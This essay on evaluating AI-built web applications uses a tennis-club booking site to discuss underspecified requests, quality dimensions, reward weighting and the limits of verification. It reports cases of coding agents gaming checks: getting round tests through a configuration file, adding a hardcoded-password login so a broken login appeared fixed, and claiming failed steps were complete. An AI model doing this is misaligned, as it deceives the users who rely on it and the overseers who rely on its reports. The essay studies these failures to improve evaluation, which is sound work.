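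In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. Clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer. Brooks thought a client could not give complete and correct requirements for a modern program before trying some versions of it, even with a software engineer's help. The Tuesday doubles group is the sort of detail Brooks had in mind, because the committee has never had to state it. Brooks recommended building a rough version early so that the client could react to it.

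Each kind of question creates a different problem for someone turning the request into a reward. The four shared answers can become tests that apply to almost any booking site. The five choices can also become tests, but only after the club has made them. A site that passes one club's tests may fail another's. Nobody can write tests for the doubles group, the rain and the secretary until somebody has used a version and complained.

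Suppose that a training task contains only the committee's sentence, and that its hidden tests assume one particular answer to each of the five choices. A model that guesses each answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently, gets all five right with probability

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

Under an all-or-nothing reward, 92 per cent of otherwise perfect sites would get 0, even though the request allowed all of them. If the tests don't check the five choices, these false negatives disappear, but a site with a cancellation rule the club would hate scores as well as any other.

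Asking the club would help, because the model would no longer have to guess the five answers and the tests could reasonably check for them. In training, though, the club is usually imaginary, so someone has to write its answers in advance or have another model play the committee. Asking helps less with what the committee has not thought of. A developer who has worked with other clubs might ask about rain, but is unlikely to ask about the Tuesday doubles group.

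Clients can also be more flexible than such a list suggests. Brooks recalled that companies around 1960 insisted on custom payroll programs because their requirements seemed too specialised for anything else. By the 1980s computers were so much cheaper that companies could no longer justify the price of a custom program to run on one, so they changed their payroll procedures to fit the packages on sale. A tennis club that gets a decent site almost for free may similarly adopt whatever cancellation rule the site comes with. Many different sites will then do, which makes the developer's job easier but the evaluator's harder, because the evaluator has to accept all the adequate sites and still reject the bad ones.

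### Instructions and tests that do not match

Underspecified requests are already a problem in training data for coding models, even for tasks much narrower than building a whole application. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines software-repair tasks much like Amazon's, taken from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes. The written instructions often include only part of what the original programmers wanted, because the rest was in private conversations or the project's conventions.

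Some instructions were only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack discussions that the model could not open. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the instruction, and others required the program to reproduce a typo in the original code. A model could follow such an instruction exactly and still fail the tests.

The Qwen team built a model judge to find these tasks. The judge explored each task's code, ran commands and read the tests, then assessed whether the instruction was clear enough to work from and whether the tests matched it. The team compared its assessments with those of human annotators using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Across five versions, the judge scored 91 to 95 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched the instruction.

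The best result on matching came when the judge saw some worked examples and the original programmers' repair. This is unsurprising, since the repair shows what they meant by the instruction. But nobody has that information for a new request, such as the one for the tennis club's site, because no original version exists.

The team also looked at how often a model solved each task. Tasks that it never solved were much more likely to have a poor instruction or mismatched tests, so a task can look difficult because it is badly specified. When the team removed the tasks that the judge considered poor and trained a model on the rest, the model did better on two sets of repair problems, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Clearer tasks therefore seem to improve training, at least for repairs.

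Filtering discards vague requests, which is reasonable if the aim is a trustworthy score, but it gives the model less practice with requests like the tennis club's. The Qwen team came closer to the club's situation by training models on user feedback. In real use, people often say what they want only after a coding agent has produced something they don't want, and the models were trained on these reactions. Scores improved on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. Such feedback can reveal wishes that nobody could have put in the request, but it comes only from people who have already received an unsatisfactory result.

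### What a longer specification can settle

An obvious reply is that the committee should write a better request. Twelve answers would fit on a page, and a developer could turn most of them into tests. For stricter guarantees, the developer could write some of them as mathematics. Here is the rule against double bookings, for any two different bookings $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{court}(a) = \text{court}(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{end}(a) \le \text{start}(b) \ \text{ or } \ \text{end}(b) \le \text{start}(a)$$

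If two bookings are for the same court, one must end by the time the other starts. Two developers can no longer read the rule differently, as they could the original sentence, and a computer may be able to prove that a program obeys it in every case, including cases that a test suite would miss. In Lehman's terms, the developer has turned part of an E-program into an S-program.

However, a site that refuses every booking also satisfies the rule, because without bookings there are no overlaps. Someone has to notice this and add a second rule, perhaps that a member who asks for a free court always gets it. But that rule conflicts with any limit on how many bookings a member can hold. If the site keeps cancelled bookings in its records and the rule against overlaps covers them, nobody can rebook a court that another member has given up. The rules also make the coach's group lessons impossible.

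Each of these faults is easy to fix once someone has seen it, but a proof that the program meets the specification will not reveal any of them, because the program does meet it. Finding them requires comparing the specification with what the club wants, which is not written down anywhere else. If the committee wrote a fuller document to check the first one against, someone would have to check that document too. At some point a person has to read the rules, or use the site, and judge whether this is what the club meant.

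The committee could instead declare that any site meeting the written list counts as a success. In some software contracts, the client agrees in advance to a list of conditions and pays when the developer has met them. The list is then a bit like the rules of Go, because it defines what counts as finished under the contract. But the club wanted a site so that members could get a court on Saturday, and meeting the list doesn't guarantee that they can.

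Training on detailed specifications is still worthwhile. A model that learned from thousands of them, each with good tests, could become very good at building what a specification describes. But whoever wrote the specifications would still decide what the club needs, and the model would get no reward for learning to do that.

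## What an evaluator of a whole web application would have to measure

Suppose the tennis club's committee has answered every question it can think of, and the developer delivers a site. Ten minutes of clicking would show whether the pages load and the booking button works, but not whether a stranger can read the members' phone numbers or what happens when two hundred members try at midnight on Monday to book Saturday's courts.

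A fuller evaluation would cover at least nine dimensions: required functions, stored data and outside services, appearance, ease of use, accessibility, security, speed under load, ease of later change, and fit to what the club wants. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, can be used to check whether this list is complete. The standard, which India reissued unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

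The two lists overlap a lot. For example, interaction capability covers appearance, ease of use and accessibility, and compatibility includes exchanging information with other products. But the first list omits reliability, which includes whether a site stays available and whether the club can get its data back after a crash. Recovery belongs on that list and fits best beside speed under load. The first list also omits safety, which matters more for a medical device than for a tennis club, and replaceability, which is part of flexibility. The club might care about replaceability in a few years if it can't move its bookings to another product.

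### Functions, stored data and outside services

A court-booking site needs to let members log in, see which courts are free, book one and cancel. Many faults appear only when someone performs several steps in sequence. For example, booking and cancelling may each seem to work, but the court may stay unavailable after a member cancels. An evaluator therefore has to test workflows, or sequences of actions with a result to check along the way or at the end.

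Developers often automate this with scripts that press particular buttons, but these scripts break when each generated site arranges and labels its buttons differently. A browser agent, which is a model that operates the site by clicking and typing, handles this variation better because it can recognise that "Reserve" and "Book now" do the same thing. Tran and colleagues gave a browser agent 964 written workflows for their 100 applications, or about ten each. The number of possible workflows is far larger. A site with 20 actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five actions.

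The screen can also show something different from what the application did, as with the dentist's "Booking confirmed" page. A thorough evaluator would compare the database before and after each action, and check the records of the payment company and the email service. The payment and email checks are fairly easy to set up, because the evaluator can run test versions of those services that charge nobody. The database is harder to check because each generated site may organise its data differently, and a check that counts the rows in a "bookings" table won't work on a site without that table.

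*BaxBench* (2025), a set of 392 tasks in which models write the server part of an application, avoids the problem by prescribing the addresses and formats through which other programs reach the server. The same tests then work for any programming language, but the tasks fix some design choices that a real client would leave to the developer.

Even with full access to the data, an evaluator can miss faults that depend on timing. A payment company may confirm the same payment twice, and a carelessly written site may then record two bookings. Someone has to think of this case before they can write a test for it.

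### Appearance and ease of use

Evaluators usually judge appearance by taking screenshots and having a person or a model compare them with a design or a rubric. Programs can check some of it directly, such as whether text overlaps or a button lies outside the screen. But a screenshot shows only one page, at one screen size, with one set of data, and a calendar that looks neat with three bookings may be unreadable with sixty. Taste also varies, and the committee might prefer a site in the club's colours even if the judge finds it ugly.

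A web application is easy to use if members can do what they came to do without much effort. The ISO standard distinguishes interaction capability, which is a property of the product, from usability, which also depends on who is using it and for what purpose. Interaction capability includes clear instructions and protection against mistaken clicks. Usability covers whether people finish, how long they take and whether they are satisfied. An evaluator can use a rubric to assess interaction capability, but needs people to use the application to measure usability.

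Browser agents are a poor substitute for those people. Many of the workflows that Tran and colleagues wrote tell the agent which page to open and which button to press, so they don't test whether a member would find the button. An agent without such instructions would be a better test, but it still wouldn't get annoyed, have trouble reading the screen without glasses, or give up and phone the secretary.

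### Accessibility

An accessible site works for people with disabilities, including blind members who use a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out the requirements, and free checkers scan a page's code for violations. These checkers can detect that an image has no text description, but they have more trouble detecting that a description is wrong, or that someone using only a keyboard can't get out of the calendar after opening it.

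*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and Bae, 2026) compared three ways of finding 78 reported accessibility barriers. The checker axe-core found 36 per cent of them, and a vision-language model that looked at the pages without operating them found 67 per cent. Agents that operated the controls, each with instructions for one requirement, found 86 per cent, but only 56 per cent of the problems they flagged were correct. A reward based on the checker would therefore miss most barriers, while one based on the agents would often penalise sites for barriers that don't exist.

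WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that scans a million home pages, warns that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible. How an evaluator counts errors also matters. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) combines three checkers and counts how many distinct requirements a site violates, out of those the checkers cover. By that count, a site with one unlabelled button scores the same as a site with forty.

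Existing websites are poor models to imitate. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected accessibility errors per home page in the 2026 scan, up from 51 a year earlier. Most of these sites presumably satisfied whoever paid for them, which suggests that clients seldom notice accessibility unless they need it.

### Security

A secure site prevents people from reading or changing things they have no right to. An evaluator can measure this by searching the code for dangerous patterns or, more convincingly, by attacking the running program and seeing whether the attack succeeds. *BaxBench* runs such attacks after its functional tests, so it can compare function with security.

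Web servers that work are often insecure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three *BaxBench* runs of 28 tasks each, with instructions that did not mention security. The models produced 26, 23 and 24 working servers. Of these, 17, 16 and 18 withstood the attacks, so 25 to 35 per cent of the working servers in each run were vulnerable to at least one attack.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found a much wider gap. They collected 150 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) from real software. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and had a coding agent write it again in three separate tasks, which covered a function, a whole file and a large part of the project. The instructions for these 450 tasks described only what the code should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed a real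 attack against it. Six models produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, and code that both worked and withstood the attack in 16.4 to 25.1 per cent.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a fault they exposed and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the files with a routine that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. Two other models used a safe version of the same routine and passed every test.

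These results show that passing functional tests can be very weak evidence of security. The percentages don't measure how often generated code in general is insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose places where earlier programmers had made a mistake, and favoured difficult ones.

The six models together wrote working and secure code in 34 per cent of attempts at tasks where the risk was memory errors, which careful programmers routinely avoid. For flaws that expose private information, the figure was 0.7 per cent. To avoid those flaws, a model has to decide which data to withhold from whom. The instructions didn't specify this, just as the tennis club's committee never mentioned that strangers shouldn't see phone numbers. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, but hardly helped with exposed information.

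Wu and colleagues also point out that a program that does nothing passes every security test. A site with no members' page, for example, can't leak members' details. A security score alone would therefore reward an empty site, and a working site that leaks data would still score well if the evaluator tested only its functions.

A coding agent can also make an application work by weakening its security. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications built almost entirely with the coding tools Claude Code and Lovable. Agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers confirmed each one. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities across 182 of the applications. In 100 cases, the coding agent had removed a visible error by weakening a protection. One agent couldn't get the login service to work, so it added a second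 way to log in with a fixed password written into the code, and the login then appeared fixed to the user.

Another 174 vulnerabilities came from designs that were good enough for a demonstration, such as storing secret access codes in the browser with encryption that anyone can undo. Deng and colleagues had no matching group of human-written applications, so their audit can't show that people do better. Security still needs its own measurement, because each of these shortcuts would leave a functional score unchanged or raise it.

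An attack test covers only the attacks someone thought to include. A site that passes may still be vulnerable to others, including new kinds that appear after the site is finished.

### Speed under load and recovery

In the ISO standard, performance efficiency includes response time, use of resources and capacity. Capacity includes the number of people using the site at once and the size of the database. A draft companion standard from ISO/IEC (2026) lists separate measures for response time and use of resources. An evaluator can test capacity by having two hundred simulated members request courts within ten seconds.

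Such a test can also expose errors in the data. Suppose two members request court 1 at the same instant, and the site finds the court free for both before it stores either booking. It then stores both. A browser agent working alone would never see this error, even if it checked the rule against double bookings.

Realistic conditions are hard to choose. The club's members may use the application in a pattern nobody predicted, and it may run on cheaper hosting than the evaluator used, with three years of old bookings in the database. Testing recovery raises similar problems. An evaluator can switch off the server halfway through a payment, or delete the database and try to restore it from a backup. But reliability also means running without interruption over a long period, which a brief test can't establish.

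### Ease of later change

The club will want changes, so an evaluator would have to measure how easily someone can make them. It could inspect the code for signs of trouble, such as very long functions or the same rule copied into six places. The ISO standard calls these internal measures and treats them as predictors of how the software will behave. A more direct test is to request changes and see whether they work.

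*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 32 web applications. For each one, a coding agent receives ten requests in turn. The first is for the basic application, and the other nine are for additional features modelled on those of real websites. Many features depend on earlier ones, and these dependencies are recorded in a graph that the coding agent doesn't see. After each added feature, a browser agent runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works together with an earlier feature, and one repeats an older test. The coding agent never learns the results, so it has to build on its earlier work, including any mistakes. Nukrai and colleagues also compared the browser agent's verdicts with those of human judges.

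Each test scores 0, ½ or 1, and the accuracy $a_r$ of request $r$ is the average over its tests. A plain average over the ten requests would assume that users carry on however bad the application gets. Nukrai and colleagues instead suppose that users have every level of tolerance between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and that each user leaves after the first request that scores below his or her level. Their main measure, Grade, is the average result across all these users. For $R$ requests it works out to

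$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \cdot \min(1, a_1, \dots, a_{r-1})$$

Suppose three requests score 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The plain average is 0.8, but the Grade is (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6) / 3, or about 0.63. The perfect third result counts for only 0.6 because 40 per cent of the users have already left.

Of the 14 models tested, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did best, with Grades of 0.694 and 0.684, and the weakest scored 0.162. For eight of the models, Nukrai and colleagues calculated a separate Grade for each kind of test. The averages were 0.58 for older features, 0.55 for new ones and 0.51 for combinations of new and old. The gaps are modest, but all eight models showed the same order. Among the last three requests, those that relied on a larger number of earlier features scored lower, so their late position in the sequence doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

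The failures of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest one reason. It often gave each page its own copy of the data, so information added on one page never reached the pages built later. On the tennis club's site, a booking might disappear from a member's list but stay on the public calendar.

Agents show a similar weakness over longer stretches of work on software other than web applications. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, assembled 69 tasks with a total of 574 steps. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent gets two to four hours for each step, always starting from its own earlier code. Most tasks involve areas such as programming languages, databases or cryptography, though one moves a web application from version 4.0 to version 8.1 of the Rails framework. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models, passed 56.8 per cent of the steps but passed every step of a task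 in only 18.5 per cent of its attempts. There were 38 tasks that no model completed.

If each step had an independent 56.8 per cent chance of success, an eight-step task would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time (0.568⁸ ≈ 0.011). The successes must therefore cluster, and across all nine models, agents passed 70.2 per cent of the steps that followed a success and 14.1 per cent of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes may be spoiling later work, or some tasks may be hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier steps, but they haven't yet run that comparison.

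The agents' own reports were not much use as an evaluation. In 52 per cent of the failed steps, the agent said the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.

Neither *EvoWeb* nor *Multi-step SWE* isolates how easy the code is to change, because a strong agent may succeed in extending messy code. To measure that, an evaluator would give the same agent sites by different builders and request the same changes to each. The evaluator would also have to repeat the security tests after every change. Deng and colleagues traced 110 vulnerabilities to protections that the coding agent had applied in some places but not others. In one application, the agent added an access check to a new group of functions and left 11 older ones open. Repeating the old functional tests wouldn't reveal the missing checks, since the old functions still worked.

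### Fit to intent

A site can do well on everything so far and still be wrong for the club. The ISO standard allows for this by defining functional suitability in terms of "stated and implied needs". The software-architecture site arc42 summarises a companion standard in *ISO 25019*. That standard covers quality in use, meaning the effects of using a product. Quality in use has three parts: how much people benefit, how far the product limits risks to things such as money and health, and how favourably people respond to it.

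The club could get evidence on each of these by counting how many bookings still reach the secretary by phone, how many courts are empty on Saturday mornings, and how many members complain. A laboratory that has only the request must rely on a rubric based on someone's guess about what the club would want. Asking the committee is better, but the committee sees only a demonstration and may miss problems that members would find in regular use. Even the club's own numbers need interpreting, since a bad booking rule or a wet June could leave courts empty.

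### Two sites and one number

A training algorithm such as GRPO needs one number for each attempt, so someone has to combine the results. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score $s_i$ on each dimension by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products.

Here are two invented versions of the club's site. Site A looks good and has every feature the committee requested. But the web address of each member's page ends in the membership number, and anyone who changes that number sees another member's phone number and email. Site B is plainer and lacks a waiting list, but it protects members' details. The committee hasn't noticed the leak and prefers Site A.

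| Dimension | Weight | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and workflows | 25% | 95 | 80 |
| Stored data and outside services | 15% | 90 | 90 |
| Appearance and layout | 10% | 95 | 60 |
| Ease of use | 10% | 90 | 70 |
| Accessibility | 5% | 80 | 80 |
| Security | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Speed under load and recovery | 5% | 90 | 80 |
| Ease of later change | 10% | 80 | 70 |
| Fit to intent | 10% | 90 | 80 |
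| **Weighted sum** | | **83.25** | **78.5** |
| **Weighted sum with a gate** | | **0** | **78.5** |

Site A wins under the weighted sum, because its looks and features more than make up for the leak. The last row adds a gate, a condition that a site must meet to get any reward at all:

$$R = c \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $c$ is 0 if the site has a critical failure and 1 otherwise. If exposing members' details counts as critical, Site A gets nothing and Site B wins.

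A gate makes sense when success on one dimension is worthless without success on another. Zeng and colleagues use one for tasks that ask an agent to make a library faster. They multiply a 0 or 1 for correct output by a 0 or 1 for sufficient speed, so a fast library that gives wrong answers scores 0.

But if the security test raises a false alarm, a gate gives an excellent site the same score as an empty folder. Gates can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 0.7 per cent of attempts produced code that withstood information-exposure attacks. If a gate required this, and attempts succeeded independently at that rate, about 95 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success (0.993⁸ ≈ 0.95). Every attempt in such a group would score 0, and GRPO would learn nothing from it because it learns from differences in score within a group. A weighted sum would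 still score a nearly finished site above a blank page.

A sensible compromise is to reject any application that has one of a few failures nobody would accept, and to score the others by adding up the remaining measurements. Someone still has to decide which failures are unacceptable and how to weight the other measurements.

### Who would choose the weights

The weights in the table are not the only plausible ones. If the weight on security rises from 10 to 16 per cent and the rest shrink in proportion, Site B overtakes Site A even without a gate. The committee's request gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 16. Leaving a dimension out of the sum is also a choice of weight, because it sets the weight to zero. A theorem about omitted attributes shows that, under certain assumptions, optimisation then drives those attributes as low as possible.

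According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the standard, priorities among the characteristics depend on who uses the system, what they want to achieve, the situation they use it in and the technical setting. The edition also lists the kinds of people with a stake in a product. For the club, these would include the members who book courts, the secretary who updates the notices, the coach who only sees a printed list of the day's bookings, and the volunteer who maintains the code and cares about keeping it tidy, though the members will never see it.

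The committee is paying, so it has a good claim to decide between a prettier calendar and a faster one. It has a weaker claim to decide how to handle the members' phone numbers, because a leak would harm the members. Data protection law may also prevent the committee from making that decision.

In training, the clients are usually imaginary, and engineers at an AI company would either choose one set of weights for thousands of them or try to infer the weights from people's choices between pairs of sites. People can judge only what they notice, which limits the second method even though it sounds more democratic. Someone comparing Site A with Site B for five minutes would probably pick Site A, and the inferred weight on security would be close to zero.

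### An ideal evaluator

An ideal evaluator would have access to the pages, the code, the database before and after each action, and the records of the payment and email services. It would watch a range of members use the site on their own phones, including people who use screen readers. It would simulate heavy traffic, hire competent attackers to try to break in, and cut power to the server. It would keep the evidence and a separate score for each dimension, so that anyone who disagreed with the weights could apply different ones.

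The evaluator would keep watching the application for at least a full season, including the Monday-night rush, the first wet weekend, the day the Tuesday doubles group finds its court already booked, and the spring subscription renewals. The club would request changes during the season, and the evaluator would repeat its earlier tests after each one.

Published guidelines and the law would set minimum standards for accessibility and privacy, which the club couldn't trade away for a nicer calendar. The club would decide matters such as cancellation rules, guests and colours. The evaluator would ask the club for its views again at the end of the season, once the members had used the site.

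Waiting a season for each score would make training too slow, so a usable evaluator has to simulate the season, with invented members who make bookings and ask for changes. The simulation can run in minutes, but it will contain a Tuesday doubles group only if someone thought to include one.

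## Is checking a web application easier than building one?

Watching the tennis club's site for a whole season could easily take more work than building it. But most people would say it is much easier to tell whether a website works than to make one, and if they are right, it should be feasible to build a good evaluator. Jason Wei defends a version of this view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site is working. Similarly, a sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check.

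This matters for training because a way of checking solutions can also be used to score attempts. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As support, Wei points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is a bit one-sided because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, which leaves few for comparison.

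Wei doesn't think checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Preparation can make checking easier, though. Reading code to check that it is correct is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can check each program in seconds.

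### Wei's five properties

According to Wei, five properties of a task determine how easily AI can learn it. Go has nearly all of them, while the tennis club's site has each of them only in part:

| Property | A finished game of Go | The tennis club's site |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the players have chosen a rule set | Everyone agrees about double bookings, but not about cancellation rules or colours |
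| Fast: checking takes a few seconds | Yes, a short program reads at most 361 points | Seconds for one page, minutes for ten workflows, months for the effects of a booking rule |
| Scalable: many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Yes for automatic checks, though each copy needs its own server, database and browser; no for human reviewers |
| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, the count is exact | Scripted checks are fairly consistent but narrow; people and model judges cover more and disagree more |
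| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions | Not from one game, which gives only a win or a loss | A score out of 100 is easy to produce, but the ranking depends on the weights |

The last row shows that a task doesn't need to have every property. Wei notes that averaging many win-or-lose results gives a continuous score. A Go program's win rate is one such score.

Engineers can improve some of the weak entries. For example, the Qwen team's judge plans all its clicks in advance, and a program carries them out. The team had considered having a model operate each generated page step by step, as a human inspector would, but decided that this would cost too much and that the model's mistakes would accumulate. Such improvements won't settle a disagreement among a club's members about how late they should be able to cancel.

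### The claim that checking is now the harder half

The Qwen team argue in *The Verification Horizon* that the old asymmetry between building and checking is reversing for coding agents. They say that producing a sophisticated program has become easy and that reliably checking it has become the harder problem.

Part of this is a change in how long checking takes relative to building. Suppose a careful check of the club's site takes a day. If a developer spends three months building the site, the check is a small part of the job. If a coding agent builds it in an hour, the check takes up most of the time, even though it is no harder than before. The Qwen team also make the stronger claim that checking is hard in itself, because people often can't say what they want until they see something that violates it.

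They list three requirements for an evaluator used in training:

- Scalability: it can produce scores cheaply enough, and in large enough numbers, for training.
- Faithfulness: its scores reflect what the user wants, and not just some narrow part of it.
- Robustness: its scores stay accurate on varied and adversarial attempts, including those of a model that is getting better at raising its score.

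They argue that most existing evaluators meet only two of these. Unit tests, which run small parts of a program and check the results, can be applied to every attempt in a training run and are fairly hard to fool. But they cover only a small part of what the user wants. For example, a test can establish that cancelling frees the court, but not that members will find the cancel button. A model judge can also check every attempt, and it can consider the button, the wording and the layout, but a model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Expert reviewers can consider all of this and are harder to fool, but nobody can hire enough of them to review every attempt.

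This scheme is useful but oversimplified. More accurately, each kind of evaluator is weakest on a different requirement. The robustness of tests depends a lot on what else the model can reach. Amazon's coding agent, for example, got around its tests with a configuration file. Experts can also miss a leak they don't look for, and their faithfulness depends on how well they know the club.

Wei and the Qwen team disagree less than they seem to, because "does the site work?" can mean at least three things:

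- Does this click work?
- Does anything fail for any user or input?
- Is this the site we wanted?

The layperson Wei describes can usually tell whether a click works. The Qwen team are mostly concerned with what the user wanted and with failures that nobody has thought to look for.

### Does this click work?

A member can check a booking application by pressing "Book" for court 2 at six o'clock and seeing whether the booking appears in the calendar. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of programming, but the member has to know what should happen. A computer that clicks the same button also needs a way to tell whether the result is correct, which software engineers call the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Researchers have worked for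 decades on generating inputs that might expose faults, with considerable success, but have made less progress on deciding automatically whether the resulting behaviour is right.

A program can detect some faults, such as a crash, without knowing the club's rules. But if the site charges a guest £8, only those rules determine whether that is a mistake. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes check a relationship between answers instead. For example, booking a court and then cancelling should leave the calendar as it was. The member's account balance, however, shouldn't return to what it was if the club charges for late cancellations. When no automatic method is good enough, the final source of information is a human, as Barr and colleagues put it.

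They compare every oracle $D$ with an imaginary one, $G$, that always gives the right answer. For any observed behaviour $a$, the oracle is sound if

$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$$

and complete if

$$G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

A sound oracle never accepts a wrong result, and a complete one never rejects a correct result. An oracle that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but achieving both properties is impossible in general. $G$ is also unknown in all but the most trivial cases, such as scoring a finished Go board. For most software, Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

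A model judge is an oracle of this fallible kind, and it may share the builder's mistakes. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) warns that a model grading its own program, or one written by a similar model, is likely to accept the faulty logic that went into it. The paper recommends using checks based on running the program, and claiming only that the program passes a particular, repeatable check for a particular specification.

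### Does anything fail for any user or input?

One working booking is little evidence that the thousands members make later will work too. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them during its working life, but it had to be able to do any of them correctly, because nobody knew in advance which ones it would be given.

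A tester can show that a program has no bugs if there are few enough inputs to try them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra therefore exaggerated slightly when he concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Suppose the club has six courts, opens for 14 hours a day and takes bookings that start and end on the hour. There are then 630 possible bookings for any one day, and 630², or 396,900, ordered pairs of bookings. A computer can run the function that detects overlaps on every pair within seconds. Trying every input won't work for the whole site, because members can perform millions of different sequences of actions.

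Large programs also need very reliable parts. Dijkstra estimated that if each of $N$ components is correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with probability of about

$$P = p^N$$

For a site with 100 components that are each 99 per cent likely to be correct, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Checking a web application is more like checking that a Go program can beat every opponent than like scoring one finished game, because the application has to work properly in all its future sessions. Checking a Go program this way is hard even though each game can be scored exactly, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

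Dijkstra's solution was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Proofs like the one for the double-booking rule work this way, but Rice's theorem limits how far anyone can automate them. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever double-book a court. Suppose a detector could do this. Take any program, and make a new one that runs the old program without access to the bookings and then, if it finishes, double-books a court. The new program double-books if and only if the old one eventually stops. The detector could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no procedure can do this.

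*The Verification Horizon* cites the theorem as independent support for the claim that perfect verification is unrealistic. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, examine this kind of limit in more detail. But a limit on a general method does not stop anyone from verifying a particular program. The club needs to check only one booking site, and the developer can make the site easy to check, for instance by sending every booking through one short function that refuses overlaps. A commenter in the online discussion *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* makes the same point about AI, arguing that engineers don't have to verify software in general if they design their own systems to be verifiable.

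The developer or the model can also supply a proof with the program. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check each step. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) argues that this suits AI well. A model's proofs can be long and ugly, because the checker rejects the wrong ones and nobody has to read the rest.

No available method of checking is both easy and conclusive. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the methods by the evidence each produces and its main weakness. Testing finds concrete failures but can't rule out others. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can cover all cases but raises false alarms. Formal proof takes a lot of work to set up. Model agents suggest failures and explanations but sometimes make things up.

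### Is this the site we wanted?

A site could pass every test, be proven never to double-book, and still annoy the whole club. Software engineers often use "verification" for checking that they have built the product right and "validation" for checking that they have built the right product. Wei's "verification" covers both, which makes the Instagram example look stronger than it is. A layperson can tell whether photos load, but Instagram already exists and its users know what to expect from it, whereas the tennis club is seeing its site for the first time.

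The committee can still learn a lot quickly. It would take a minute to reject a site for booking restaurant tables. Smaller mismatches take longer, and Wei's diet example fits them better than Instagram does. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A new cancellation rule is also quick to write but slow to evaluate.

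Automatic tests don't remove the work of checking a web application. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code. The tool produces the tests together with the code, so the developer has to check whether the tests capture the intent. The paper describes this as shifting mental effort without reducing it. People can only make so much of this effort, and MIT Sloan reports that AI use has so far been concentrated in work whose results people can check quickly, such as summarising text.

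### Things that are easier to make than to check

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, goes further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Many people get the intuition that checking is easier than solving from an open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, such as certain puzzles, are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this comparison only covers problems whose solutions were easy to check in the first place.

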